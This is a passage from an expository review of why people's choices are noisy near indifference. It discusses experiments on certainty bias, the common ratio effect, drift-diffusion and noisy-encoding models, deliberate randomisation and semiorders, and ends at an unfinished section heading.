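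Participants made half of their choices at 10 cents a pixel (high pay) and half at 5 cents (low pay). They spent longer on the high-pay choices and switched between the lines more often, but they were not detectably more accurate. Doubling the pay would have made errors rarer if the noise were a fixed number of cents, so this suggests that the noise came from judging the lengths rather than from weighing the money.

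Many participants also favoured the option on one side of the screen, more often the left. Duffy and Smith's model fitted the data much better when it allowed for each participant's side bias. An elicitor who always puts the immediate payment on the left could mistake this bias for impatience, so randomising the sides is worthwhile.

Duffy and Smith compared logistic with normal noise using the Akaike information criterion, which scores models on how closely they fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The logistic version did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. In simulated data, the same method identified the true distribution at least 92% of the time. I would still not put much weight on the logistic version's better scores. The simulated participants were all identical, and a mixture of people with different amounts of normal noise has heavy tails, which can make it look logistic. The logistic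 version was ahead by 42 to 53 points in the simplest models, but when each participant could have their own noise scale and side bias, its lead was never more than 6 points and in one case disappeared.

Response times rose as the lines became more similar. Each pixel of difference reduced the time by about 0.13 seconds on average, which adds up to five seconds between the hardest and easiest pairs.

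Duffy and Smith also found that wrong answers took 0.8 to 1.1 seconds longer than right ones, after adjusting for the difference in length between the lines, the length of the longer line and the participant. The gap was about two seconds at the start of the session and shrank by roughly 0.02 seconds per choice.

This doesn't show that slow thinking causes errors. Some pairs may have been harder than their measured lengths imply, for example because of where the lines appeared on the screen, which would make answers both slower and less accurate. Duffy and Smith tested for this by checking whether correctness was correlated with the part of the response times that their regression left unexplained. They found a correlation when they used response time in seconds, but not when they used its logarithm. The lack of correlation in the logarithmic version is only weak evidence against hidden differences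 in difficulty, because this kind of regression largely removes such correlations by construction.

### When people favour the certain option

In the experiments so far, the size of the gap was the main predictor of errors. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the error rate at a given gap can also depend on whether a simple rule points to the better option or the worse one.

In their first experiment, 166 students guessed which of two urns a computer had drawn four balls from. In one block, the left urn held seven black balls and three white, and the right urn held three black and seven white. The students knew how likely the computer was to pick each urn.

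Two different situations can each give the left urn a 70% probability of being the right guess. In the first, the computer picks the left urn 70% of the time, and the sample is uninformative because it has two balls of each colour. In the second, the computer picks the left urn only 30% of the time, but the sample has three black balls. The expected payoff from guessing correctly is the same in both, so a model in which errors depend only on the payoff gap predicts equal error rates. But in the second situation, a student who ignores the sample and guesses the urn the computer usually picks will choose the less likely urn.

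Students made many more errors at comparable payoff gaps in situations of the second kind. They gave nearly twice as much weight to the initial probabilities as to the sample, although Bayes' rule weights them equally. Within each kind of situation, students still made fewer errors as the payoff gap grew.

The second experiment tested a rule that matters more for preference elicitation, which is to take a certain option when there is one. Suppose someone follows this rule with probability α, and when following it picks the certain option with probability P. The rest of the time they compare the utilities, with noise. When the utility gap is zero, the comparison is a coin toss, so they take the certain option with probability

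(1 − α)/2 + αP.

This is the probability of a correct answer if the certain option is very slightly better, and of an error if it is very slightly worse. The share of correct answers therefore jumps by α(2P − 1) as the gap passes through zero. Without the rule, α is zero and there is no jump.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues estimated the risk aversion of 128 students from 32 choices between risky lotteries, then used the estimates to calculate the gap in value between the options in a separate set of choices. When one option was certain, about 24% of answers were correct where that option was very slightly worse, and 77% where it was very slightly better. Their formal estimate of this jump was 55.5 percentage points. To produce it, students must have followed a rule favoring the certain option in about 56% of these choices, or more if they sometimes failed to pick that option when following the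 rule. Choices between two risky options showed no significant jump.

Errors were slower than correct answers when the certain option was the better one, but faster when it was the worse one, as we would expect if a quick rule caused many of the errors in that case. A slow answer is therefore not always more likely to be wrong.

The jump could also reflect a preference for certainty itself. The estimates came from choices without a certain option, so they would not include this preference. People's true indifference points would then differ from the estimated ones, and many of the "errors" would be choices of what they prefer. The same preference could produce some of the response-time pattern once the researchers pool answers from different people, because people are quick to take a certain option they strongly prefer. The experiment shows clearly that certainty affects choices at a given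 estimated gap, but it is less clear whether this effect is a mistake.

The practical problem for an elicitor is similar either way. Suppose a binary search asks people to choose between a gamble and a series of sure sums. If people take the sure sum about 77% of the time when their other choices imply that the two options are equally good, the search will tend to settle on a lower sum than those other choices imply. Repeating each question would reduce the noise but not this shift.

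### The common ratio dispute

Suppose someone chooses between 16 euros for certain and an 80% chance of 25 euros, and then between a 25% chance of 16 euros and a 20% chance of 25 euros. The second choice divides both probabilities in the first by four, so expected utility theory implies that a person who prefers the 16 euros in the first should prefer the 25% chance of 16 euros in the second. People often take the sure sum in the first choice but the riskier option in the second, which economists call the common ratio effect. In a well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of participants chose a sure sum over a riskier option, but 65% chose the riskier option when both probabilities were divided by four.

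*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy et al., 2023) reviewed 143 versions of the common-ratio experiment, with 14,909 observations. The effect appeared in 59% of the versions, the reverse effect in about 10%, and neither in 30%.

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) argues that this effect doesn't necessarily show that people violate expected utility theory, because noise near a tie could produce it by itself. Scaling down the probabilities, as in the earlier example with one-in-four chances, shrinks the utility gap and makes errors more common. With logistic noise, s = 2.5 and an initial gap of 5, people who prefer the sure sum would choose it 88% of the time but would choose its scaled-down version only 62% of the time, even if their preferences stayed the same.

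The argument doesn't depend on the logistic curve. In their appendix, McGranaghan and colleagues suppose that the noise in the second question has the same distribution as in the first, but k times as wide. If k is greater than 1, the probability of choosing the safer option moves towards one half.

For people who prefer the gamble, the probability of choosing it would also move towards one half, so they would choose the certain option more often. But experimenters have usually picked sums for which most participants prefer the certain option, so overall, participants choose the gamble more often.

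McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations. A participant states what sure sum would be as good as the 80% chance of 25 euros, and then what sum would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as the 20% chance of 25 euros. Under expected utility theory, the two sums are equal. Among 900 online participants, the researchers found no systematic difference of the kind the common ratio effect would require. The same participants also made ordinary choices, which the researchers used to show how noise can produce the effect in people who don't have the underlying preference.

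Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, dispute the conclusion, pointing out that the argument depends on additive utility noise. Under random preferences, scaling down the probabilities leaves the choice frequencies unchanged, so any systematic shift would be evidence against expected utility theory.

They propose a stricter test that works under both kinds of noise. Additive noise can pull a person's choices towards fifty-fifty but not past it, so they count a common ratio effect only when a majority chooses the sure sum and a majority chooses the riskier option in the scaled-down version. By this standard, 41% of the 143 earlier versions show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice data, both figures are 10%.

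The stricter test is sound for one person who answers each question many times, but less safe for a group whose members each answer once. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the sure sum with a utility gap of 5, and one third prefer the gamble with a gap of 20. All obey expected utility theory and have logistic noise with s = 2.5. In the first choice, 59% of the group will take the sure sum, but in the second only 45% will take the safer option, because the larger subgroup is now close to a tie and the smaller one is not. The group passes the stricter test for a common ratio effect although none of its members has the underlying preference.

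McGranaghan and colleagues used an approach that allows for such mixtures, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that it almost never detects real violations of expected utility theory. In 10,000 simulations of people who followed prospect theory, a leading alternative, this approach rejected expected utility theory three times, while the stricter test rejected it 9,727 times. Their objection to the approach's low power is fair, but it doesn't show that the stricter test is right when people in a group differ.

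They also criticise the valuations. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the money. This person values the 80% chance of 25 euros at 16 euros, and would also answer 16 in the scaled-down question. Suppose also that noise raises or lowers the utility of the gamble by 0.5, with equal probability. The person then answers 20.25 or 12.25 euros in the first question, an average of 16.25, and 36 or 4 euros in the second, an average of 20. The average valuations differ even though the person follows expected utility theory.

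In this example the bias looks like the common ratio effect, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. But noise could hide a real effect if it is larger in the first question. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that a wide range of average valuations is compatible with expected utility theory if the amount of noise can differ freely between the questions.

How often preferences reverse also depends on the amounts on offer. Earlier experiments mostly used sums for which the two options had similar average payoffs. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what a hypothetical person who follows prospect theory would choose in 3,645 combinations of sums and probabilities. The person's preference reversed in only 383 of them. An experiment that covers a wide range of amounts will therefore find few reversals even if everyone has this person's preferences.

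McGranaghan and colleagues establish that a shift in choice frequencies isn't enough to show a preference for certainty, since ordinary noise can cause the same shift. The lottery experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues is better evidence for such a preference, or for a rule with the same effect, because it compares choices at similar utility gaps. If noise depended only on the gap, people at a tie would take the certain option half the time, not 77% of the time. In the raw data, students also showed the usual asymmetry, choosing the sure sum and then the riskier option in 35% of the matched pairs of questions and the reverse in 8%. By itself, though, that asymmetry is open to McGranaghan and colleagues' objection.

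### Repeated moral choices

Moral choices have no measurable right answer, and few people have practice making them. Boerstler and colleagues found a stability of 86–88% on their divisive kidney questions, which means that two of a participant's answers to the same question, picked at random, will disagree about a fifth of the time. Attema and Brouwer found a similar rate of disagreement, 22%, on the third question of a binary search about health.

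Boerstler and colleagues also found that participants' answers were less stable on comparisons that took longer and on those they said were harder. The evidence was stronger for difficulty. Neither measure relies on the estimated weights, so these results strengthen the evidence for the link they found between instability and close scores. But a comparison can be difficult without being a near tie, for instance when one patient has children and the other has spent more years on the waiting list.

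Some changes of answer reflect developing views rather than noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a study that, like Boerstler and colleagues', repeated six kidney comparisons both within and across sessions. The repeats within a session help separate noise from views that develop between sessions. The researchers also varied the number of trade-offs between the patients, to make some comparisons harder, and randomised the order in which the patients' features appeared.

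In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while reasoning about it. For two of them, the feature was a patient's dependents, and the change came when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Others said that they needed more information and that it might change their answer. If an elicitor pools answers from before and after such a change, a model with fixed preferences will treat the change as noise and overestimate the noise scale.

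## Why close choices take longer and go wrong more often

The logistic error curve describes how often people err at each utility gap, but it doesn't explain why they err or how long they take. In the line-length experiment, the closest pairs produced the most errors and the slowest answers. The drift-diffusion model accounts for both. Other explanations are that people register the options imprecisely before comparing them, and that they vary their answers on purpose.

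### Accumulating evidence until it reaches a bound

Psychologists have used the drift-diffusion model since the 1970s, at first for memory and perception. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision*, explain it with a task in which an observer judges whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Most of the dots move randomly, so the evidence at any moment may be misleading. The observer adds up the evidence until one direction is far enough ahead.

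A choice between two sums of money can work the same way. The balance of evidence starts at zero and moves towards the better option at an average rate u, equal to the utility gap, while random fluctuations push it up and down. The person chooses the better option if the balance reaches the bound a before −a, and the worse option if it reaches −a first. The size of the bound is the amount of evidence the person requires before answering. A common interpretation is that the balance fluctuates because people draw on one memory or consideration after another, and these don't all favour the same option.

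*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting formulas for fluctuations with a variance of 1 per unit of time. The probability of choosing the better option is

1/(1 + e<sup>−2au</sup>),

and the mean decision time is

(a/u) tanh(au),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 towards 1. As u shrinks to zero, the mean time approaches a². Time spent reading the question and pressing the button comes on top.

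Without the bounds, the evidence at time t would be normally distributed with mean ut and variance t. For any t, the normal density at a is e<sup>2au</sup> times the density at −a, so the odds of a right answer are e<sup>2au</sup>. (The condition that the evidence has not hit a bound earlier affects both sides equally and cancels out.) At the moment of choice, the evidence is either a or −a, and with these odds its average is a tanh(au). Since the evidence grows at an average rate of u, the mean time is a tanh(au) divided by u. At an exact tie, the evidence has no average direction, but its average square grows by 1 per unit of time and has to reach a², so the mean time is a².

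| Utility gap u | Accuracy, a = 1 | Mean time, a = 1 | Accuracy, a = 2 | Mean time, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 | above 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 3.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 3.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 |

The accuracy formula is the logistic curve with noise scale s = 1/(2a), so the model provides a mechanism for logistic noise. It also implies that the noise scale depends partly on how careful the person chooses to be. Hurrying participants would therefore increase the measured s.

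In the running example, suppose each pound of utility gap adds 0.1 per second to the average rate, and a = 2. The noise scale is then 2.5 pounds, as before. If the earlier answers are right, the six questions of the binary search take 1.0, 3.0, 2.4, 3.9, 3.8 and 4.0 seconds of thought on average. The last three take almost two thirds of the total time, although the person has only a 22% chance of getting all three right.

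The same parameters determine speed and accuracy, so knowing one limits what the other can be. For example, when accuracy is 75%, the mean decision time must be 91% of its value at a tie. Palmer and colleagues fitted the curves for speed and accuracy to data from two rhesus monkeys that had judged the direction of moving dots and answered with an eye movement. Three parameters per monkey (the bound, the monkey's sensitivity to the motion and the time not spent deciding) were enough to match its speed and accuracy at each strength of motion.

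### More evidence helps little near a tie

Near a tie, accuracy is about 1/2 + au/2 and the mean time is about a², so doubling the bound a doubles the person's small advantage over guessing but quadruples the time. At u = 0.1, raising the bound from 1 to 2 increases accuracy from 55% to 60%. A bound of 2 gives 88% accuracy at u = 0.5, but reaching the same accuracy at u = 0.1 would require a bound of 10 and take 76 units of time, compared with about 1 unit for a bound of 1.

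This could be why Duffy and Smith's participants spent longer on the better-paid line comparisons without becoming detectably more accurate. If someone takes 10% longer over a near tie, their bound has risen by only about 5%. At u = 0.1, that improves accuracy from 55.0% to 55.2%, a difference too small for an experiment of ordinary size to detect.

### When to stop deliberating

With a fixed bound, right and wrong answers to the same question take equally long on average, because the odds of a right answer are e<sup>2au</sup> no matter when the person answers. But Duffy and Smith found that wrong answers were about a second slower. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, show how wrong answers could be slower when a person decides sensibly how long to think.

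If each unit of time has a constant cost, c, then someone who knows the size of the utility gap but not which option is better does best by choosing once the evidence for either option reaches a fixed bound. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, they attribute this to chance and continue as though they had just started.

People choosing between two meals usually don't know how much they prefer one to the other. In the main model of Fudenberg and colleagues, the person starts with a normally distributed belief about each option's utility, with variance σ₀². If α measures the noise in the evidence, the variance falls to 1/(1/σ₀² + t/α²) after time t. Further evidence changes their mind less and less. Balanced evidence also now suggests that the options are about equally good. For both reasons, the person should eventually accept a much weaker balance of evidence. After a long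 time the best bound is approximately

1/(2c(1/σ₀² + t/α²)),

which falls towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/t. The person should also think for longer when they start out more uncertain. Fudenberg and colleagues expect people to spend more time choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the utility gap is the same.

A falling bound makes slow answers less reliable. In the notation used above, someone facing a gap of 0.5 will be right 73% of the time if they answer when the bound is 1, but only 62% of the time if they answer after it has fallen to 0.5. The best bound can rise for a while before it falls, so accuracy on a single question need not decline steadily. But Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, averaged over many questions, slower answers are never more accurate than faster ones, provided the person's initial beliefs match the questions they face.

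Pooling answers from different questions can produce the same pattern even with a fixed bound, since quick answers come mostly from questions with large gaps. Comparing different people can reverse the pattern, because someone who finds thinking effortful will use a low bound, answer quickly and make more errors than a patient person.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested the model on data from 39 hungry people who had rated 70 foods and then made 100 choices between pairs of them. They treated the difference between two ratings as the utility gap. A bound that falls over time fitted significantly better than a fixed one for 36 of the 39. Directly comparing the speed of right and wrong answers was less decisive. The difference was significant for only 12 people, all of whom were faster when right.

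Ratings measure utility imperfectly, so hidden differences in difficulty could also make slow answers less accurate here, as with the line lengths. Rahul Bhui avoided this problem in a later experiment by showing people moving dots and paying them in proportion to the number that moved in the direction they chose. Fudenberg and colleagues report that quicker decisions were again more accurate and that a falling bound again fitted better. This supports a falling bound but doesn't show that people stop at the best moment. Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that any bound is optimal for some pattern of time costs, so the prediction of a falling bound depends on assuming that the cost is constant.

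### Is it wasteful to deliberate over a near tie?

A person who picks the worse option loses the utility gap between the two, which is tiny near a tie. In the table above, raising the bound from 1 to 2 reduces the expected loss from errors by 0.075 at a gap of 0.5, but by only 0.005 at a gap of 0.1, where it also adds more time. Someone who knew that the gap was 0.1 would do better to toss a coin than to think until they reached a bound of 1, unless they valued a unit of time at less than about 0.005.

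People find out that a choice is close only by thinking about it. Fudenberg and colleagues show that maximising the chosen option's expected utility minus the cost of time is equivalent to minimising the expected loss from errors plus the cost of time. The best policy therefore already allows for how little is lost by an error near a tie, and its slow decisions are still mostly close ones. A long delay that looks wasteful in hindsight may have been needed to check that nothing important was at stake.

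People would waste time deliberating if they never lowered the amount of evidence they need before choosing. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a model with a fixed bound, where this amount stays constant, predicts longer response times for close choices than people show, so people seem to settle for less evidence to some extent as they deliberate.

It is sensible for participants to put little thought into near ties, but this may not suit the elicitor, whose binary search depends on those answers. Many experimenters pay people according to one of their choices, which gives participants the least reason to think hard when the options are nearly equal in value. In the running example, guessing on the 70.31-pound question costs the participant at most 31 pence.

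### Noise in how people register the options

In the drift-diffusion model as described so far, noise enters when people compare two values. Woodford (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*, argues that some of it enters earlier, when people take in the amounts and probabilities they use to work out those values. Someone can read "70" correctly and still have only an approximate sense of how large it is.

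Woodford describes a model that he developed with Mel Win Khaw and Ziang Li. A person chooses between a sure sum C and a gamble that pays X with probability p. Each sum produces an internal reading, which is normally distributed around the logarithm of the sum with standard deviation ν. The person knows that the readings are unreliable, so they adjust each one towards the sums they expect to see. If the logarithms of those sums have standard deviation σ, they give a reading the weight β = σ²/(σ² + ν²) and put the rest on their expectation. They then choose whichever option seems to pay more on average. The probability that they choose the gamble is

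Φ((log(X/C) − (1/β) log(1/p))/(ν√2)).

Suppose σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.13, so β = 0.8, and the choice is between 10 pounds for certain and a 50% chance of X. A prize of 20 pounds would make the average winnings equal, but the person chooses the gamble half the time only when X reaches about 23.80 pounds. They look risk-averse although they are trying to maximise their average winnings. The adjustment makes the two sums seem closer together than they are, so the prize has to be larger to compensate. If ν were half as large, 20.90 pounds would be enough.

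This kind of noise therefore shifts the fifty-fifty point and also makes answers inconsistent. Khaw and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two effects: participants whose answers were more erratic also appeared more risk-averse. A conventional model with a curved utility function and separate noise does not predict this correlation.

Their participants' choices also depended on the ratio of X to C rather than on the absolute sums. This is evidence against noise of a fixed size in expected utility, but it doesn't distinguish noisy encoding from random preferences. Random preferences with the utility function used earlier for gambles predict the same result, because multiplying both sums by the same factor doesn't change which option is better at any given value of ω.

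Experiments that vary the amount of noise give stronger evidence. In one that Woodford cites, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people what sure sum would be as good as a simple gamble. People tended to overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, as though pulling each probability towards one half. This bias grew when the researchers made the probabilities harder to take in by presenting them as two-stage lotteries.

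Accuracy also depends on the range of numbers people see. Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin asked people to decide quickly whether a two-digit number was above or below 65. People were slower and made more mistakes with numbers close to 65, and they did worse on these numbers when the session covered a wider range. The proposed explanation is that the brain has a limited capacity to distinguish numbers and spreads it over the range it expects. If this holds for preference questions, a person's noise scale depends on the offers the elicitor has already made.

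Noise in separate readings of each sum can't fully explain the errors. In *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) showed 112 people two sequences of seven numbers, one pair at a time, and asked which had the higher average (or, in half the trials, the lower). They used the same sequences throughout but changed which numbers appeared together. Accuracy was 74% when each number appeared beside one of similar size, and only 52–53% when it didn't.

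Participants seem to have compared the numbers pair by pair and distorted or garbled the large differences. If they had valued each sequence separately and then compared the totals, the pairing would have made no difference. Each pair was on screen for less than a second, which may have forced them to compare pair by pair. Still, the result is a problem for any model in which errors depend only on the overall gap, including the drift-diffusion model with an average rate of u.

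Accumulation and noisy encoding are still compatible. The evidence a person accumulates could be repeated noisy readings of the sums, or of the differences between them, and Woodford accepts that the comparison may be noisy too.

### Varying answers on purpose

In 1985 the economist Mark Machina suggested that people might choose inconsistently because they prefer a mixture of two options to either one alone. Suppose someone sees two reasonable ways to value a pair of gambles. Under the first, gamble A is worth 10 pounds and gamble B is worth 4. Under the second, the values are reversed. If they are cautious and judge each option by its lowest valuation, they will value each gamble at 4 pounds. A coin toss between the gambles is worth about 7 pounds under both valuations, so they will prefer the toss.

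Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested for this by repeating questions in two ways. Eighty students chose between pairs of lotteries. At first, the repetitions were far apart and unannounced. Later, the students knew they would face the same question three times in a row. Only one choice from these two parts counted for payment, so the students could not build a portfolio of lotteries by varying their answers.

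When questions were repeated far apart, 90% of students changed at least one answer, and 71% did so even when the repetitions came in a row. In a questionnaire, the vast majority of those who changed their answers in a row said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. When Agranov and Ortoleva let the students pay about 5 cents to have a computer toss a coin for them, 29% did so at least once. In a separate test, participants were asked three times in a row to choose between the same sums of money, paid at different times, and 34% varied their answers.

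Agranov and Ortoleva argue that neither changing moods nor noisy deliberation can explain why people change their answers when a question is immediately repeated. A mood should last for three questions, and someone who has just compared two lotteries doesn't need to do so again. As they acknowledge, this argument relies on assumptions about timing that the standard models don't include. If people reconsider the question each time, the drift-diffusion model also predicts inconsistent answers.

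Agranov and Ortoleva also argued that the size of the utility gap did little to explain inconsistency, which occurred almost entirely on questions they had classed as hard. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that "hard" mostly meant "close". The average payoffs of the two lotteries differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones. Agranov and Ortoleva had also used response times in a pilot study to design the two groups, and people are slower near a tie. A regression that includes the labels "hard" and "easy" therefore leaves little for the gap to explain.

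In the first of three new experiments, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed 103 students 37 pairs of lotteries, four times each, never repeating a pair twice in a row. Students chose less consistently when the two lotteries were closer in utility, which the researchers calculated from a separate set of choices. The students then saw each pair once more and could choose any mixture of the two lotteries in steps of a quarter. If students had been mixing on purpose, those who now chose a 3:1 mixture should have split their four earlier answers in about that ratio.

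In the 945 cases where students chose a mixture, the split of their four earlier answers matched it only 15% of the time. Someone who picked at random with the intended probabilities would have matched it about 40% of the time, since four tries often miss the exact split. In 61% of the 945 cases, the student had given the same answer all four times. Of the 716 cases with inconsistent answers, about half came from students who then chose no mixture for that pair.

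Explicit coin tosses were uncommon in the other two experiments. In one, halving all the payoffs, which brings the options closer in value, raised the share of choices people left to a free coin toss from 4.7% to 5.5%. In the other, people took the coin 11.9% of the time when it was free and 4.5% when it cost money, and 165 of the 221 participants never paid for it.

These results suggest that hedging explains little of the inconsistency that elicitors usually see. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) likewise finds that under 15% of observations fit a strict preference for mixing. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did not retest the finding about immediate repetitions, and they accept it as evidence that some people like to randomise when the opportunity is obvious. On the other side, *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicates the original results and finds that inconsistency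 depends on conflicts between salient features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, and that task difficulty doesn't explain it.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

All of these explanations can account for inconsistent answers near a tie, so observing more inconsistency there doesn't favour any of them. The table lists experimental changes that would help distinguish their simplest versions.

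| Change to the experiment | Drift-diffusion, average rate u | Noisy encoding | Deliberate randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider range of sums in the other questions | no effect | more errors | no effect |
| All payoffs ten times larger | fewer errors, if the utility gap grows | same error rate | depends on the person's preferences |
| Less time to answer | more errors | more errors and a larger bias | no clear prediction |
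| One option dominates the other by a small amount | many errors | many errors | no errors |
| Same question again at once, with a warning | inconsistent only if the person weighs the options afresh | inconsistent only if the person registers the sums afresh | inconsistent |

Neither kind of noise easily explains how people choose when one option dominates the other. In the first experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, only four of the 103 students were inconsistent on a pair in which one lottery always paid 103 tokens and the other 98, although the utility gap was small. People who compare options feature by feature, as Mezzadri and Woodford's participants seem to have done, would find this choice easy because every comparison favours the same lottery.

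Offering more than two options allows another test for telling random utility from deliberate randomisation, one that pairwise questions alone can't provide. In random utility models, adding an option to a menu can never make an existing option more likely to be chosen. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2019) show in *Deliberately Stochastic* that deliberate randomisation typically breaks this rule. For example, a person might ignore gamble B until the menu includes a gamble C that hedges it well, and then mix the two.

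How much an elicitor can gain by repeating a question depends on why the answers are inconsistent. If the person weighs the options afresh each time, random fluctuations average out, but a bias from noisy encoding would stay the same however many times they answered. Someone who likes to hedge might split their answers evenly at every offer from 66 to 74 pounds. Even hundreds of repetitions would then locate only that range, because it contains no single indifference point.

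## Equal value, difficult comparison and "too close to call" answers

Someone can hesitate over a question for three reasons. The two options may be equally good to them. One may be better, but by too little for them to notice. Or the options may be hard to compare because each is better in a different way, like a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby. Inconsistent answers alone don't show which reason applies. The reason matters because a person who struggles to compare two flats may still lose a lot by choosing the wrong one.

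### The small-improvement test

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells an example attributed to the statistician Leonard Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still can't decide between it and the pony. If the first bicycle and the pony had been exactly equal in value, anything better than the bicycle would also have been better than the pony, so the bell would have settled the choice.

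The psychologist Amos Tversky used the example of a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome, and a trip to Paris with a small cash bonus, say one pound. Everyone would take Paris with the pound over Paris without it, so someone exactly indifferent between Paris and Rome would take Paris with the pound over Rome. If the pound doesn't settle the choice, exact indifference doesn't explain why the person found it hard to choose.

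Noise makes the test harder to interpret. If someone values the two trips equally and chooses with logistic noise of scale s = 2.5 pounds, they will choose Paris with the extra pound over Rome only 60% of the time. But a model in which errors depend only on the utility gap also predicts 60% when the alternative is Paris without the pound, because the gap is still one pound. Someone who always takes the extra pound when both trips are to Paris, but chooses Paris with the extra pound over Rome only slightly more than half the time, doesn't fit that model.

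### Differences too small to notice

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, questioned the usual assumption that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone indifferent between A and B and between B and C is also indifferent between A and C. His example is a row of 401 coffee cups, like the one described earlier, in which the sugar increases from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. If indifference were transitive, a person who can't tell neighbouring cups apart would have to be indifferent between the first cup and the last, even if they clearly prefer one cube to five.

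Luce replaced the usual ordering with a semiorder. On a finite set of options, a semiorder can be represented by a utility function u and a fixed threshold δ, where the person prefers a to b exactly when u(a) − u(b) > δ. Suppose someone prefers less sugar in their coffee and has a threshold of half a cube. They can't tell a cup with 1 cube from one with 1.4, or a cup with 1.4 from one with 1.8, but they prefer the cup with 1 cube to the one with 1.8.

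Luce defined semiorders by conditions on preferences alone, without mentioning utility. No option is preferred to itself, and two further conditions hold for any options a, b, c and d:

- If the person prefers a to b and c to d, they also prefer a to d or c to b.
- If the person prefers a to b and b to c, they also prefer a to d or d to c.

A semiorder can explain why a person stays undecided in the small-improvement test. Suppose a person's threshold is 5 pounds, and they value a trip to Paris at 70 pounds and a trip to Rome at 74. A bonus worth 6 pounds raises Paris to 76. The person notices the bonus when comparing the two Paris trips, but Rome is within 5 pounds of both, so they remain undecided between Rome and either Paris trip.

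Improving each option in turn gives a stricter test. With the same bonus, Rome is worth 80 pounds, and the person clearly prefers it to Paris at 70. Luce's first condition implies that if someone prefers Paris with a bonus to Paris alone, and Rome with a bonus to Rome alone, at least one of the bonuses must settle the choice between the cities. If neither does, a fixed threshold on a single scale of value can't explain the answers, and the person probably finds the trips hard to compare.

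One of the trips may be better for this person even though they can't work out which, or there may be no fact about which is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that options can be "on a par", so that neither is better but they aren't equal. In that case neither answer is an error in the sense used so far. The models below assume that each option has a definite value and that people have trouble comparing those values.

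### Equal gaps but unequal difficulty

Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed in 1969 that errors can depend on more than the size of the gap between two options. They asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. The results reproduced by He and Natenzon cover three of these rectangles. One was slightly larger than the other two, which had equal areas. The inmates chose the largest rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when the shapes differed more, even though the difference in area was the same.

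Models based on the gap alone imply strong stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. The inmates split 50:50 between the two equal rectangles, so under these models the 85% and 67% should have been the same. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, note that Tversky and Russo proved strong stochastic transitivity equivalent to a form of independence. In pairwise choice, independence means that if A beats some third option more often than B does, A also beats every other option at least as often as B does.

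He and Natenzon study a more flexible model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976. The probability of choosing A over B is

F((u(A) − u(B))/d(A, B)),

where d measures how different the options are and F is an increasing function with F(−x) = 1 − F(x). If F is logistic, d acts as a noise scale that varies from pair to pair. The rectangle results then imply that d was about 2.5 times as large for the pair with different shapes.

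The function d must behave like a distance, so the distance from A to C can't be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the value gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. The ratio of gap to distance for A and C is therefore at least as large as the lower of the other two ratios. So if someone chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the model implies that they choose A over C at least 60% of the time. He and Natenzon call this property moderate transitivity and prove that a slightly stricter form of it is the model's only testable implication.

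Thurstone's model with correlated noise is a special case in which d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two random terms, and d is smaller for similar options.

Experiments with lotteries show the same pattern. He and Natenzon describe a study in which Alireza Soltani and colleagues adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery for each of 21 students until the student was about equally likely to choose either. The students chose a third lottery, which had a larger prize and a higher chance of winning than the low-risk one, over the low-risk lottery 95% of the time but over the high-risk lottery only 78% of the time. Female túngara frogs choosing between recorded mating calls also violated strong but not moderate transitivity. They chose call B over A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%, but B over C in only 69%.

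### Measuring the difficulty of a trade-off

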